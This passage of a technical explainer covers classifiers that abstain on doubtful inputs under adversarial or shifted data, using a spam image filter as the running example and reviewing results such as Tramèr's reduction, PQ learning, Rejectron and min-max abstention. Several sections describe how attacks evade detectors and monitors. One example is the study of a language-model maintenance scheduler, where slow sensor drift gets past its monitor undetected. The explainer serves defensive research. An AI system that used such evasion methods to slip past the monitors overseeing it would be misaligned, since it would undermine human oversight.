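| Margin of 8 levels | 49.7% | 47.7% | 2.6% | 11.7% | 0.087 |
| CARL, moderate weight on attacks | 64.4% | 34.3% | 1.3% | 28.2% | 0.078 |
| CARL, higher weight on attacks | 52.8% | 46.5% | 0.8% | 12.1% | 0.070 |

CARL does better here mostly because it makes fewer mistakes on ordinary images. Its attackable share is close to that of the margin rule, although CARL faced six kinds of attack and the margin rule faced one. On handwritten digits, however, CARL cut the attackable share by more than half for the same error on ordinary images.

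All these methods gain robustness by answering fewer ordinary inputs. Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2021), in *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining*, proved that this trade-off exists in two-class problems however the designer chooses the abstention region.

Using the attackable share also understates the classifier's loss if the attacker can choose which image to alter. A spammer will find one of the 12% that work and send it repeatedly, so every one of his uploads causes a mistake. The loss in the last row then rises from 0.070 to 0.149, and referring everything would give a lower loss.

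### Charging more for rejecting small changes

Laidlaw and Feizi do not penalise abstaining on an altered image, however slight the alteration. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, show that this can hide how easily an attacker can make a classifier abstain. An earlier method for recognising handwritten digits rejected only 1.8% of ordinary images and seemed fairly robust to changes as large as 0.4, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. But changes of at most 0.02 made it abstain on 99.3% of test images. If a self-driving car's classifier abstained this easily on a speed-limit sign, a person might have to take over because of a trivial blemish.

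Chen and colleagues therefore make the loss from rejection depend on the size of the change, z. Their *step* loss is 1 up to some fraction of the limit ρ and zero beyond it. Their *ramp* loss is

(1 − z/ρ)^k,

where k controls how fast it falls. With k = 2 and a limit of 8 levels, rejecting a change of 2 levels costs 0.56 and rejecting a change of 6 levels costs 0.06. The *total robust loss* is the worst outcome the attacker can cause on each image, whether a mistake or a rejection, averaged over all images.

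Abstaining near the boundary can do well by this measure. Suppose every ordinary image is correctly labelled and at least ¾ρ from the boundary, and the classifier abstains within ¼ρ of it. A change of less than ½ρ can't move an image into the abstention region, so the classifier still labels it correctly. A larger change, up to ρ, can cause an abstention but not a mistake, because crossing the boundary and leaving the region on the far side takes more than ρ.

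The practical version searches around each input for a small change that alters the label, and abstains if it finds one. Chen and colleagues set the search distance so that the classifier rejected about 5% of the ordinary images it labelled correctly. They then designed attacks against this rule. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8 levels, the total robust loss was about 0.43, compared with 0.50 for the best rule based on confidence. The earlier method's loss was 0.72 when rejecting altered images carried no penalty, and 1.00 when rejecting images changed by up to 5% of the limit counted as a mistake. When the attacks used changes twice as large as those in training, the best loss rose to 0.78.

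The stratified loss suits a service that can hardly function without an answer, because it penalizes rejecting an unaltered input as heavily as a mistake. A fixed cost c describes the image filter better, because a moderator needs the same time to review a picture however little the spammer has changed it. The stratified loss can also be used only in tests, because measuring the change requires the original input, which nobody has once the classifier is in service.

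### Turning a detector into a classifier

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that, with unlimited computing time, a defence that reliably rejects altered pictures can be turned into one that labels them correctly when the changes are half as large.

Call a detector robust on an ordinary input x at distance ρ if it labels x correctly and, for every input within ρ of x, either gives the right label or abstains. From such a detector, Tramèr builds a classifier that never abstains and is robust at distance ρ/2:

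1. Run the detector on the incoming input x′. If it gives a label, return that label.
2. If it abstains, search within ρ/2 of x′ for any input that the detector accepts, and return the label of that input.

Suppose the attacker has moved x by at most ρ/2 to get x′. The search must succeed, because x is within range and the detector accepts it. Any input the search finds is at most ρ/2 from x′, and so at most ρ from x. Since the detector is robust at that distance and did not abstain on the input found, its label is right. A similar argument shows that an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

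Conversely, a classifier that is robust at ρ/2 can be turned into a detector that is robust at ρ. The detector abstains whenever the classifier gives a different label to some input within ρ/2 of the incoming one. Suppose an attack at distance ρ from the original input x got past this detector with a wrong label. The point halfway between them would have the same wrong label, because it is within ρ/2 of the attack. But it is also within ρ/2 of x, where the classifier is always right, so no such attack exists. The detector answers fewer ordinary inputs, since it also abstains on those where the classifier isn't robust.

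The search in step 2 is intractable for a large neural network, so the construction doesn't produce a practical robust classifier. It also doesn't prove that robust detection is impossible, or that finding a good detector takes a long time. In particular, proofs that robust classification needs too much *computation* do not carry over to detection.

The reduction matters in practice because it does preserve the amount of training data. Extra computation at test time is not known to make classifiers robust, and Tramèr cites evidence that what they lack is data. A remarkable claim about detection therefore implies a similarly remarkable claim about classification, and deserves the same scrutiny. He checked 14 published detectors, and for 12 of them the reported results implied classifiers far more robust than any then known. One detector for CIFAR-10 was reported to have 75% robust accuracy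 at a distance for which the implied classifier would also have reached 75%, while the best real classifier reached 30%. Most of the 14 had been tested only against fixed attacks that ignored the detector, and other researchers later broke many of them.

The theorem requires a measure of distance in which two changes of size ρ/2 never add up to more than ρ. Patch attacks are usually measured by the number of adjoining pixels altered, which lacks this property, so the theorem doesn't cover the spammer's coloured rectangle. The theorem also covers only detectors that check each input separately, whereas Goldwasser and colleagues obtain guarantees against arbitrary test sets by examining a whole batch.

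### Detectors under direct attack

Results against fixed attacks are weak evidence of how a detector would do against attackers who know how it works, but some recent tests still use only fixed attacks. *TriScore* (Gursoy and Mansard, 2026) combines three signals from a trained network: its energy score, the input's closeness to a decision boundary, and how much the prediction changes when the image is flipped or cropped. The combination had a better average score than 15 other detectors on all four networks tested, and several of the others did little better than chance on at least one network. The attacks targeted only the classifier, so the results don't show how well the combination would do against an attacker who also tried to evade the detector.

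Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, studies large changes that turn a picture into coloured noise but leave the network's label and confidence intact. A second, independently trained network recognised only about 49% of such CIFAR-10 images, while the attacked network gave all of them their original labels. Detectors based on confidence or energy caught none. A Mahalanobis detector caught all of them at first, but none once the attacker took it into account. The images often failed to fool other networks, particularly when made from larger photographs, so keeping a model private may help against this attack. Privacy is weaker protection in general, since some attacks need only the classifier's answers.

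Training a detector against adaptive attacks helps to some extent. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, leave the classifier unchanged and train a second network, the verifier, on attacks designed to fool both. The system abstains when the verifier gives a low probability to the classifier's label. The table shows how many successful attacks on the classifier each detector caught at a false-alarm rate of about 5%, when the attacker targeted that detector. In the first two columns of results, the attacker could change each pixel by up to 8 levels, while in the last, the limit was on the total change across all pixels.

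| Images | Best standard detector, per-pixel limit | Verifier, per-pixel limit | Verifier, total limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.6% | 39% | 3% |
| SVHN, house numbers | 2.4% | 42% | 2% |
| STL-10, photographs | 0.2% | 47% | 62% |

With the running example's costs and an outside share of 10%, catching 39–47% of attacks gives a loss of 0.079–0.087, which is better than referring everything. Catching 2–3% gives about 0.119, slightly worse than having no detector. The verifier was trained only on attacks with the per-pixel limit, and on two of the three collections its ability to catch them did not transfer to the other kind of attack. Nearly all of the benefit came from adaptive training. Without it, almost every attack on CIFAR-10 got through.

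These figures easily pass Tramèr's test. On CIFAR-10, the verifier stopped at most about 43% of attacks with changes of 8 levels, while by 2021 the best classifiers already correctly classified about 79% of images attacked with changes of 4 levels.

Adversarial training can make a classifier more accurate under attack without making its mistakes easier to detect. Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026), in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, compared six established methods of adversarial training under the same conditions. Methods with higher accuracy under attack were often no better at ranking correct answers above mistakes, and some were worse. In one comparison, three strong methods labelled roughly 50–55% of attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly. A selector that recognised all the correct answers would have accepted more than half of the images, but the real selectors could accept only 18–26%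 while keeping the error rate to 5%.

Sournac and colleagues' method trains the network to keep both its label and its uncertainty stable under attack, and it improved on the established methods at both. But their main test used attacks designed to cause a wrong label, not to make the network confident in it. An attacker who tried to do both would probably do more damage.

### Forcing the classifier to abstain

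Some attackers may want to exhaust the reviewers, delay other people's inputs or make the owner switch the selector off, none of which requires a wrong answer.

A fixed abstention cost can understate this threat because it ignores the limit on how many uploads moderators can check. Each spam upload sent to a moderator counts as a cost of 0.1, a tenth of the cost of successful spam. Suppose a site receives 10,000 ordinary uploads a day, its detector flags 500 of them, and its moderators can check 1,500 uploads. If an attacker adds 9,000 strange but harmless pictures and the detector flags 90% of them, the moderators receive 8,600 referrals and can check only 17%. The site can publish the rest unseen, which lets real spam through, or hold them back, which blocks about 410 ordinary pictures a day. Reviewing near-identical pictures together helps if the attacker sends copies, but not if he varies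 them.

The threat is also greater when the attacker can alter other people's inputs. *ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) measured this on a system that uses a language model to schedule maintenance, with NASA data on jet engines. A separate monitor checks each prediction of an engine's remaining life, which should never rise and should fall by at most one cycle per cycle of use. The monitor refers predictions that break this pattern to a human planner.

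The monitor referred 2.7% of cases under normal conditions. Small changes to the sensor readings, chosen to trigger the monitor, raised this to 96%. The system made no wrong decisions under attack, but each decision cost $43 in staff time and produced no useful maintenance, compared with a total cost of $6.90 per decision in normal operation. Arunkumar and colleagues have no defence against this attack.

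Arunkumar and colleagues point out that forced abstention is at least conspicuous. A quieter attacker, who kept every change small enough to pass, gradually shifted the history against which the monitor judged later readings. In an idealised test, this attacker triggered needless maintenance decisions on 64% of readings from healthy engines, and the monitor caught none of the attacks before they did harm. Forced abstention is easier to notice because the owner knows how often the monitor abstains on normal data, so a much higher rate across many engines is evidence of an attack. Arunkumar and colleagues suggest building a statistical test on this and limiting how many referrals each engine can generate, but they have tested neither idea. The system would also need a rule for handling engines that reach the limit.

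A wider abstention margin can protect against forced mistakes while making abstentions easier to force. If a classifier abstains within a distance m of its boundary, an attacker who can make changes of size ρ can force an abstention on any input within ρ + m of the boundary. If the margin is widened from zero to ρ, the attacker can cause mistakes only on inputs the classifier already gets wrong, but can force abstentions from twice as far away. With c = 0.1 and enough moderators, the wider margin may well be worthwhile, but it becomes a liability when the moderators cannot keep up.

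## Using a batch of unlabelled test inputs instead of an estimate

A spammer who adapts can quickly make an estimate of r(x) out of date, but a filter doesn't always need to identify a picture's source. If the true rule is in the version space, the set of classifiers that fit the training labels, then any label they all give a picture is correct, whoever sent the picture. The strictest policy is therefore to answer only when all these classifiers agree.

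### Answering only when every candidate agrees

In *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully*, Rivest and Sloan (1988) require a learner to be *reliable* and *useful*. It is reliable if the program it produces gives either the right answer or "I don't know" on every possible input. It is useful if, with high probability, that program abstains on at most a small fraction of inputs drawn from the training distribution. Reliability covers adversarial inputs too, but usefulness covers only the training distribution, so an adversary can make the program abstain constantly but can't make it err.

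Their method lists all the formulas that fit the examples and answers only when they all give the same answer. The list is short only for simple concepts, so a teacher breaks a complicated concept into a series of simple ones. In their example, a learner works out who counts as a dependant under a simplified version of US tax rules. One lesson covers whether someone is the taxpayer's child or parent, and another whether the person is under 19 or in college. Each lesson joins two simpler conditions with "and" or "or", which leaves few formulas to list. The finished program may be unable to classify an unusual case, such as an orphaned great-great-great-granddaughter, but it will then answer "I don't know" instead of guessing.

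Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, dropped the training distribution. In their framework, an adversary chooses the inputs one at a time. With high probability, the learner must never give a wrong answer and must keep its abstentions below a fixed limit. After each abstention it sees the correct label, as the image filter would when a moderator decides. If the family of classifiers is finite and the labels contain no noise, the learner can abstain whenever the classifiers consistent with the labels so far disagree. The new label then eliminates at least one of them, so a family of N classifiers causes at most N − 1 abstentions. For example, suppose one of a bar's ten regulars starts a fight whenever he is there, unless another regular, the peacemaker, is there too. There are 90 possible pairs of instigator and peacemaker, so the learner abstains at most 89 times before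 it can predict what will happen with any of the 1,024 possible groups.

Candidates can also agree about inputs that look unfamiliar. Suppose the cost of using a road is a weighted sum of three features with unknown weights. A road with features (1, 1, 1) costs 3, and one with features (1, 0, 0) costs 1. A road with features (0, 1, 1) must cost 2, because its features are the first road's minus the second's. A distance score might reject this road as unlike the others, even though the data determine its cost.

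However, a learner that must never be wrong may have to abstain very often. Li and colleagues consider rules that require certain yes-or-no features to be present, such as "has a red border and contains text". With n features, a learner that guesses "no" when uncertain makes at most n + 1 mistakes, while one that must never err may need on the order of 2 to the power n/2 abstentions. For 40 features, this means at most 41 mistakes compared with about a million abstentions, which at c = 0.1 would add up to a loss of about 100,000.

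Noise makes the learner abstain more. If labellers disagree about one kind of picture, the learner has to estimate how often they call it explicit. To be 95% confident that its estimate is within five percentage points, it may abstain 738 times on that kind. Arbital's *Reliable prediction* notes that such guarantees are hard to prove for families more complicated than a small finite set or a class of linear predictors. The older requirement of reliability and usefulness is also hard to meet, even when P and Q are the same. Goldwasser and colleagues cite a 1990 proof by Jyrki Kivinen that learning rectangles in this sense takes an exponential number of examples.

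A very simple family shows why. For each possible picture, the family has one candidate that labels that picture explicit and all others normal. Suppose one of these candidates is correct and every training picture is normal. For any picture outside the training set, the version space still contains the candidate that labels it explicit, and all the other surviving candidates label it normal. If 1,000 distinct new pictures arrive, the strict policy therefore refers them all, for a combined loss of 100. Labelling them all normal would give a loss of at most 1, because only one of them can be explicit. This happens even if the new pictures come from P, and even though the family's VC dimension is only 1.

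The strict policy would be justified if pictures were repeated. A spammer who has the explicit picture could upload it 1,000 times, and the label "normal" would be wrong every time. A filter that classifies each upload separately cannot distinguish 1,000 copies of one picture from 1,000 different pictures, but a filter that processes all the uploads together can count the copies.

### PQ learning

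Goldwasser and colleagues turned this observation into a general method. Their learner receives n labelled inputs from P and n unlabelled inputs from Q. It produces a classifier and a region of inputs on which the classifier will answer. The learner *PQ-learns* a family if, for every P, every Q and every true rule in the family, it achieves

(abstention rate under P) + (error rate under Q) ≤ t

with probability at least 1 − δ. The designer can choose any t and δ above zero, and the number of inputs needed must grow no faster than a polynomial in 1/t and 1/δ. The error rate counts wrong answers as a share of all test inputs, including those on which the classifier abstains.

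The definition also indirectly limits the abstention rate under Q, which can exceed the rate under P by at most the total variation distance between P and Q. If the filter abstains on 3% of ordinary uploads and the outside share is 10%, it abstains on at most 13% of all uploads.

The unlabelled test inputs are necessary even for intervals on a line. If every training point is negative, the positive interval could lie in any gap between neighbouring training points. Suppose a selector had to choose which region to accept before seeing the test inputs. If it rejected all the gaps, it would reject nearly every future ordinary input. If it accepted a gap, every test input might be a positive in that gap.

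A selector that sees the batch can reject only the gaps that contain more than, say, ten test inputs and answer "negative" elsewhere. The positive interval lies inside a single gap, so the selector makes at most ten mistakes, however large the batch. If P and Q are the same and the two samples are the same size, it rejects only about 0.6% of test inputs.

*Rejectron*, the main algorithm of Goldwasser and colleagues, extends this idea to any family of bounded VC dimension:

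1. Train a classifier on the labelled inputs, and begin by accepting every input.
2. Among all classifiers that fit the training labels, find the one that disagrees with the trained classifier on the most accepted test inputs.
3. If they disagree on more than a fraction t of the batch, reject every input on which they differ, then repeat step 2.
4. Otherwise, stop.

The strict policy abstains whenever there is any disagreement, but Rejectron ignores disagreements that affect only a few test inputs. In the example with one explicit picture, each rival classifier disagrees with "normal" on one picture, so Rejectron rejects that picture only if it appears many times.

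The limit on errors follows from the stopping rule. The true rule fits the training labels, so it is one of the classifiers that step 2 considers. If the trained classifier were still wrong on more than a fraction t of the batch, the true rule would disagree with it on all those inputs, and the algorithm would not have stopped. This holds for every batch, so the adversary may know the classifier, the training data and the algorithm's code. The only requirement is that the algorithm chooses its rejections after the adversary has chosen the batch.

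The limit on abstentions depends on the number of rounds. Each round rejects more than a fraction t of the batch, so there are fewer than 1/t rounds, and only a few classifiers from the family define the rejected region. This region contains no training inputs. It is unlikely that 100,000 ordinary training inputs would all miss a region this simple while many fresh ordinary inputs fell inside it.

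A smaller t lowers the limit on errors but leads to more rounds, which raises the limit on abstentions. The two limits are equal when t is roughly √(d/n), where d is the VC dimension. For example, with d = 10 and 100,000 inputs in each sample, Goldwasser and colleagues' bound is 5.9% for errors and 5.9% for abstentions on ordinary inputs, with 99% confidence.

Ordinary learning has a better rate, about d/n, but they prove that no PQ learner can achieve it for every family. Suppose d = 10, n = 100,000, and nearly all test inputs are of a kind that makes up 1% of ordinary inputs. The training set then contains about 1,000 inputs of this kind, enough to reduce the error on them to about 10/1,000, or 1%, ignoring logarithmic factors. If the classifier answers them, it gets about 1% of the test inputs wrong. If it abstains, it rejects 1% of ordinary inputs. Either way, the test error and the rejection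 rate on ordinary inputs add up to about 1%, which equals √(d/n) and is a hundred times d/n.

### The handwriting experiment

Goldwasser and colleagues tested the approach on handwritten letters. They trained classifiers on 56,000 examples of eight lower-case letters and used two test sets, each half made up of fresh lower-case examples. The other half of the first set was capitals. For the other half of the second, an adversary found one misclassified example of each letter and made 3,000 copies of it, each with a single pixel changed by at most 4 brightness levels out of 256.

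They compared their approach with SelectiveNet, a neural network trained to abstain without seeing test inputs.

| Test inputs | SelectiveNet: abstained | SelectiveNet: wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary lower-case letters | 21.1% | 0.02% |
| Set with capitals | 45.9% | 0.8% |
| Set with copied mistakes | 24.0% | 76.8% |

The last error rate probably describes only the copied letters, since half of that set was ordinary letters and SelectiveNet got almost all of those right. Either way, SelectiveNet did well on the capitals and failed badly on the copies. The method that used the test batch had low error on both sets and rejected few ordinary letters.

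However, that method was the simplest version of their second algorithm, not Rejectron. It amounts to estimating the density ratio, so the experiment is better evidence for looking at the batch than for Rejectron. The attack also suited the method unusually well because eight pictures and their near-copies made up half the test set. A spammer who sent fewer copies, or varied them more, would be harder to detect.

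### Minimising the worst possible loss

PQ learning has no abstention cost. Kalai and Kanade put the cost back and choose the abstentions directly. Let π_i be the probability of answering the i-th test input, and let m_v(x_i) be 1 if a candidate v disagrees with the trained classifier on that input and 0 if they agree. If v is the true rule, the average loss on the batch is

(1/n) Σ [(1 − π_i)c + π_i·m_v(x_i)].

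Their method, *min-max abstention*, chooses the probabilities that minimise this loss for the worst v in the version space. They emphasise that the problem has no unknowns, because the filter already has the training labels, the batch, the family of classifiers and c, and does not need P, Q, the outside share or r(x).

Balsubramani (2016), in *Learning to Abstain from Binary Prediction*, had already used the min-max idea to combine the answers of several existing classifiers on an unlabelled batch, with a fixed penalty for abstaining. The worst case there is over all labellings of the batch that are consistent with each classifier's measured error rate. This works when the batch comes from the training distribution, but a spammer can make those error rates meaningless. Kalai and Kanade instead require only that the true rule fit the training labels, which holds whatever the batch contains.

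The difficult step is finding the worst candidate. Goldwasser and colleagues had discovered that an ordinary training procedure can do this if it receives some deliberately false labels. In Kalai and Kanade's version, the procedure works on an artificial data set containing:

- 4n² copies of each training input with its correct label
- about 3nπ_i copies of each test input with the opposite of the trained classifier's label

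The second group contains at most 3n² copies, so misclassifying even one training input would add more error than missing every false label. The procedure therefore fits every training label and then matches as many false labels as it can. It returns the candidate that disagrees most with the trained classifier, counting disagreements more heavily on inputs the filter is more likely to answer.

In the earlier interval example, the positives are at 3 and 5 and the negatives at 1 and 8. If the trained classifier labels everything from 2 to 6 positive, and the batch has one input at 2.5 and three at 7, the false labels are negative at 2.5 and positive at 7. The interval from 2.8 to 7.5 gives all four inputs their false labels and still fits the training data, so answering all four could produce four mistakes. The method then lowers the probability of answering where the worst candidate disagrees,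 raises it elsewhere, and searches again until it can make almost no further improvement.

### The bound and its proof

Kalai and Kanade prove that the expected loss is at most

c·|P − Q| + 2d·lg(3n)/n,

where |P − Q| is the total variation distance and lg is the logarithm to base 2. The second term is the usual bound for learning without any shift, apart from constants and logarithms. With d = 10, n = 100,000, c = 0.1 and an outside share of 10%, the distance is at most 0.1 and the bound is 0.010 + 0.0036, or about 0.014. Rejectron's guarantee gives 0.075 with the same numbers, or 0.048 if the owner adjusts t to suit the abstention cost. Always abstaining costs 0.1.

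They also prove a version for an adversary. Nature draws an ordinary batch, and an adversary who knows everything replaces as many inputs as he likes. With probability at least 1 − δ over the ordinary data, whatever he does, the loss is at most

c × (fraction replaced) + [2d·lg(2n) + lg(1/δ)]/n.

The proof depends on a short lemma, which states that the filter's worst-case loss cannot exceed that of abstaining on exactly the replaced inputs. The filter has no information about which inputs were replaced, but it minimizes worst-case loss over every possible choice of inputs to abstain on, including that one.

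This benchmark's loss is easy to bound. It incurs a loss of c for each replaced input. On the remaining inputs, the candidates disagree with the trained classifier no more often than they would on the whole ordinary batch. Since the true rule is one of the candidates, the filter's actual loss is no greater than its worst-case loss. Standard learning theory limits how much candidates can disagree on an ordinary batch, which the adversary cannot change.

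In the example with a single explicit picture, suppose a batch starts as 1,000 different new pictures from the ordinary distribution, and a spammer replaces 200 of them with copies of the explicit picture. The trained classifier labels everything in the batch "normal".

| Policy | Largest possible total loss |
|---|---|
| Answer everything | 200 |
| Abstain on every new picture | 100 |
| Abstain only on the copies | 20 + 1 = 21 |

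The lemma guarantees a total of at most 0.1 × 200 + 1 = 21, because any candidate disagrees with "normal" on at most one picture in the original batch. Abstaining on the copies meets this bound. Random abstention does slightly better, at 20.9, by answering each copy with probability 1/200.

If the spammer instead sends 200 *different* pictures, at most one can be explicit, so the filter answers on all of them and risks a loss of 1, even though they all came from outside. The method abstains when an answer could lead to a high loss, not merely because an input comes from an unfamiliar source.

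Kalai and Kanade also show that a fixed cost avoids the √(d/n) limit on PQ learning. In the example where nearly all test inputs belong to a kind that makes up 1% of ordinary ones, the filter can abstain on the whole kind. The resulting loss is about c, which the bound already allows because P and Q barely overlap. Their method can still give a guarantee like that of Goldwasser and colleagues, on average, if the owner mixes a small share of the real test inputs into a batch of ordinary ones and sets a suitably low abstention cost. The filter then can't reject many ordinary inputs without incurring too much loss.

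The same approach works for linear regression, where the program predicts a number. For example, a hospital whose records contain no high-risk patients might predict a treatment's chance of success. Kalai and Kanade assume that the expected outcome is a linear function of the patient's features, and they measure loss by squared error. Because individual outcomes are noisy, there is no exact version space, so they use all linear functions whose predictions on the training data are close to those of the best fit. Maximising the loss over this set is harder than flipping labels, but they reduce it to a problem with known efficient solutions. The expected loss is at most c·|P − Q| plus a constant times log(n)/√n.

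### Trading abstentions against a density ratio

Total variation distance can overstate the difficulty. Suppose training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and test inputs between 0 and 0.5. The distance is 0.5, but no input is more than twice as common in testing as in training, so answering every input at most doubles the error rate. That may be much better than abstaining on half the inputs.

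Kalai and Kanade's sharper bound allows for this. For any density-ratio limit k of at least 1, the expected loss is at most

c·Σ max(0, q(x) − k·p(x)) + k·2d·lg(3n)/n.

The sum measures how much of the test distribution exceeds k times the training distribution. A larger k reduces the bound's abstention term but scales up its error term. The bound holds for every k, including the one that makes it tightest, and running the filter doesn't require choosing that value.

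This has the same form as the worst-case loss that Taylor derived in *conservative classifiers*, which was c·Σ max(0, q(x) − d·p(x)) + d·b. Taylor's d is a multiplier that corresponds to k, and the error bound b corresponds to 2d·lg(3n)/n, where d is instead the VC dimension. Kalai and Kanade's proof compares their method with Taylor's policy, using k in place of the multiplier d. Taylor's policy requires p and q. Min-max abstention requires neither, and its worst-case loss is at least as low on every batch, apart from a tiny numerical tolerance.

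In the earlier example of common and rare pictures, rare ones were 8.9 times as frequent in the test stream as in training. The table gives the bound for two limits, assuming that this ratio is the same for every rare picture and that d = 10 and c = 0.1.

| Labelled inputs (and test inputs) | k = 1 | k = 8.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.0115 | 0.0324 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0083 | 0.0038 |

With 100,000 labelled pictures, the lower limit is better. With a million, the classifier is accurate enough that the bound is lowest at k = 8.9, which means answering every input.

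A spammer who picks out the rare pictures that the filter misclassifies can invalidate Taylor's calculation. Kalai and Kanade's bound still holds because it is based on comparing P and Q picture by picture. The spammer's selection can increase the distance between P and Q, but never above the outside share, so the bound for 100,000 pictures is still about 0.014.

### When the true rule is not in the family

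All these guarantees assume that one classifier in a known family labels every input correctly. If that is false, the classifiers that fit the training data can agree on a wrong answer. In the earlier example with positives at 3 and 5, the true rule might label 4 negative, which no interval containing 3 and 5 can do. Rejectron and min-max abstention would then both answer "positive" at 4, and an adversary could make them wrong on the whole batch by filling it with inputs at 4.

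Goldwasser and colleagues prove a limit for the case where even the best classifier in the family makes some errors. If its error rate is up to η on both the training and test distributions, no algorithm can guarantee that errors under Q and abstentions under P are both below √(η/8). When η is 2%, as for ordinary images in the running example, this limit is 5%. Rejectron comes close to the best possible guarantee, but reducing the limit to 1% would require a family whose best classifier has an error rate below 0.1%.

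A better result holds for some kinds of random labelling error, provided each label is more likely right than wrong. However, the number of extra training examples Rejectron then needs grows at least as fast as n². For n = 100,000 that means billions, so the result has little practical use for the image filter.

A richer family is more likely to contain the true rule, but it also leaves more disagreement among the candidates. With c = 0.1, an outside share of 10% and a VC dimension of 10, the basic bound beats always abstaining once n reaches about 2,900. With a VC dimension of a million, which is not large for a neural network, n has to be about 690 million. In the extreme case, a network can fit all its training labels together with any labels on the batch. The worst candidate then disagrees with every answer, so min-max abstention refers everything to the moderator.

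Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022) met this problem when they adapted Rejectron to neural networks in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*. They pointed out that Rejectron handles only two classes and has no protection against overfitting. Their version trains a new network to keep the right labels on the training data while disagreeing with the original network on the test batch. If training went on too long, the new network disagreed on almost everything, including ordinary inputs.

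They therefore stop early and use ordinary inputs for comparison. If networks learn to disagree more easily on the test batch than on an ordinary batch of the same size, the test batch has probably shifted in a way that affects the classifier. The table compares how often their test and the best of seven other methods in each case detected a real shift, with a false-alarm rate of 5%.

| Data | 10 test inputs: new test | 10 test inputs: best other | 50 test inputs: new test | 50 test inputs: best other |
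|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs collected a second time | 35% | 33% | 92% | 74% |
| Tissue slides from other hospitals | 97% | 42% | 100% | 89% |
| Heart-disease records from other health systems | 45% | 15% | 100% | 98% |

Disagreement is informative even with very few inputs. But in these tests the whole batch came from the new source, which is easier to detect than a 10% share of outside inputs. The test also shows only whether the batch as a whole has shifted, not which inputs to reject. However, Ginsberg and colleagues found that the original network was more accurate on inputs that none of the new networks disagreed about, so the method could also guide abstentions. Early stopping makes the method practical, but it also means that the guarantees for Rejectron no longer apply.

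### Waiting for a batch

A website can't hold every upload until 100,000 have arrived. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that it could publish pictures immediately, run the selector each day, and send rejected pictures to a moderator who can remove them. This limits how long a spammer's picture stays up but doesn't prevent harm during the first day. A hospital that learns late that a group of scans looks unusual could still discover a new disease.

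Kalai and Kanade also show how to decide on a single new input. The filter keeps an earlier batch, replaces one member with the new input, and runs the method again. The expected loss is the same as before if the new input comes from the same Q as the stored batch. A spammer who changes tactics overnight violates this condition, because yesterday's uploads contain no copies of today's picture.

The batch may also need to be large. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, when an adversary chooses the batch, keeping the error rate plus the rate of abstention on ordinary inputs below t can require on the order of d/t² test inputs and as many labelled ones. With d = 10 and t = 0.05, this is 4,000 of each, ignoring constant factors. A clinic that sees 50 patients a week would need about 80 weeks to collect that many test inputs.

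### What an average leaves out

Kalai and Kanade's bound for a shifted distribution limits the expected loss, so the loss on a particular batch may be higher. In their example, half the test inputs are of a kind that never occurs in training. Some batches contain more of these inputs than others by chance, and each one incurs an average loss of at least c. For any method, there is a fixed positive probability that the loss on a batch of n inputs exceeds c·|P − Q| by at least c/√n. At c = 0.1, c/√n is 0.01 for 100 inputs and only 0.0003 for 100,000. The adversarial version of the bound avoids this problem by counting the inputs actually replaced.

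Averaging over inputs matters more, because a bound of 0.014 on a batch of 100,000 permits a total loss of about 1,400, and the filter could incur all of that loss by publishing 1,400 explicit pictures. The bound also weights every mistake equally, so it offers little protection where a single wrong answer would be disastrous. The strict policy protects against such an answer, provided that the family contains the true rule.

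The classifier may also abstain mainly on one group of people. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss commercial programs that infer gender from photographs of faces and are highly inaccurate for people with dark skin, probably because they were trained mostly on light-skinned faces. A selective classifier could satisfy every bound by refusing to answer for most dark-skinned people. Goldwasser and colleagues advise against PQ learning in such cases and recommend collecting more representative data, even at greater expense, or sometimes not using machine learning at all.

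## What can be computed in reasonable time

Rejectron and min-max abstention both rely on a training routine that finds the best-fitting classifier in a family, even when some labels are false. Their guarantees cover how many inputs this routine needs, but not how long it takes. Computer scientists usually call an algorithm efficient if it runs in *polynomial time*, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. For many simple families, no known routine runs in polynomial time.

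A *halfspace* is a classifier that multiplies each feature of an input by a weight, adds up the results, and answers "yes" if the total passes a threshold. With two features, the boundary is a straight line with the "yes" inputs on one side. If some halfspace fits every label, linear programming finds one in polynomial time. But the batch methods deliberately give test inputs false labels, so usually no halfspace fits every label. Finding the halfspace with the fewest mistakes is NP-hard, so most computer scientists believe no algorithm can do it quickly in every case.

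### Substituting a neural network

A developer can train a neural network on the same artificial data instead. The method still runs, but it loses its guarantee, which depends on the routine finding the worst candidate.

Suppose the developer runs Rejectron with an error limit of 5%, and the trained classifier is wrong on 8% of the batch. The true rule fits the training labels and disagrees with the classifier on that 8%, so a perfect search would find a disagreement at least that large. If network training finds only classifiers that disagree on 3%, Rejectron stops and all the errors get through the filter. Min-max abstention has a similar problem because its guarantee needs an upper bound on the worst-case loss, and the worst candidate the network finds gives only a lower bound.

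This kind of failure is hard to notice because the missing candidate would differ from the classifier on test inputs, which have no labels. When ordinary training goes badly, by contrast, the developer sees a high error rate on labelled inputs held back from P. The substitute may still work well in practice, but only experiments can show that.

### Reliable learning

PQ learning doesn't need the full routine. *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021) proved that PQ learning is equivalent to *reliable agnostic learning*, where "agnostic" means that the labels may be arbitrarily noisy. A reliable learner must almost never call a negative example positive, and it may miss only slightly more positives than the best classifier in the family that has no false positives. A mirror-image version limits false negatives instead.

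Their algorithm, *Slice-and-Dice*, first trains an ordinary classifier, then handles the pictures it calls "normal" and those it calls "explicit" separately. For the "normal" group:

1. Combine ordinary pictures, with their correct labels, and test pictures, all labelled "explicit".
2. Run the reliable learner. It finds a rule that calls as many test pictures explicit as it can while almost never doing so for a normal ordinary picture.
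3. Reject every picture that this rule calls explicit, and repeat until the rule catches almost nothing.

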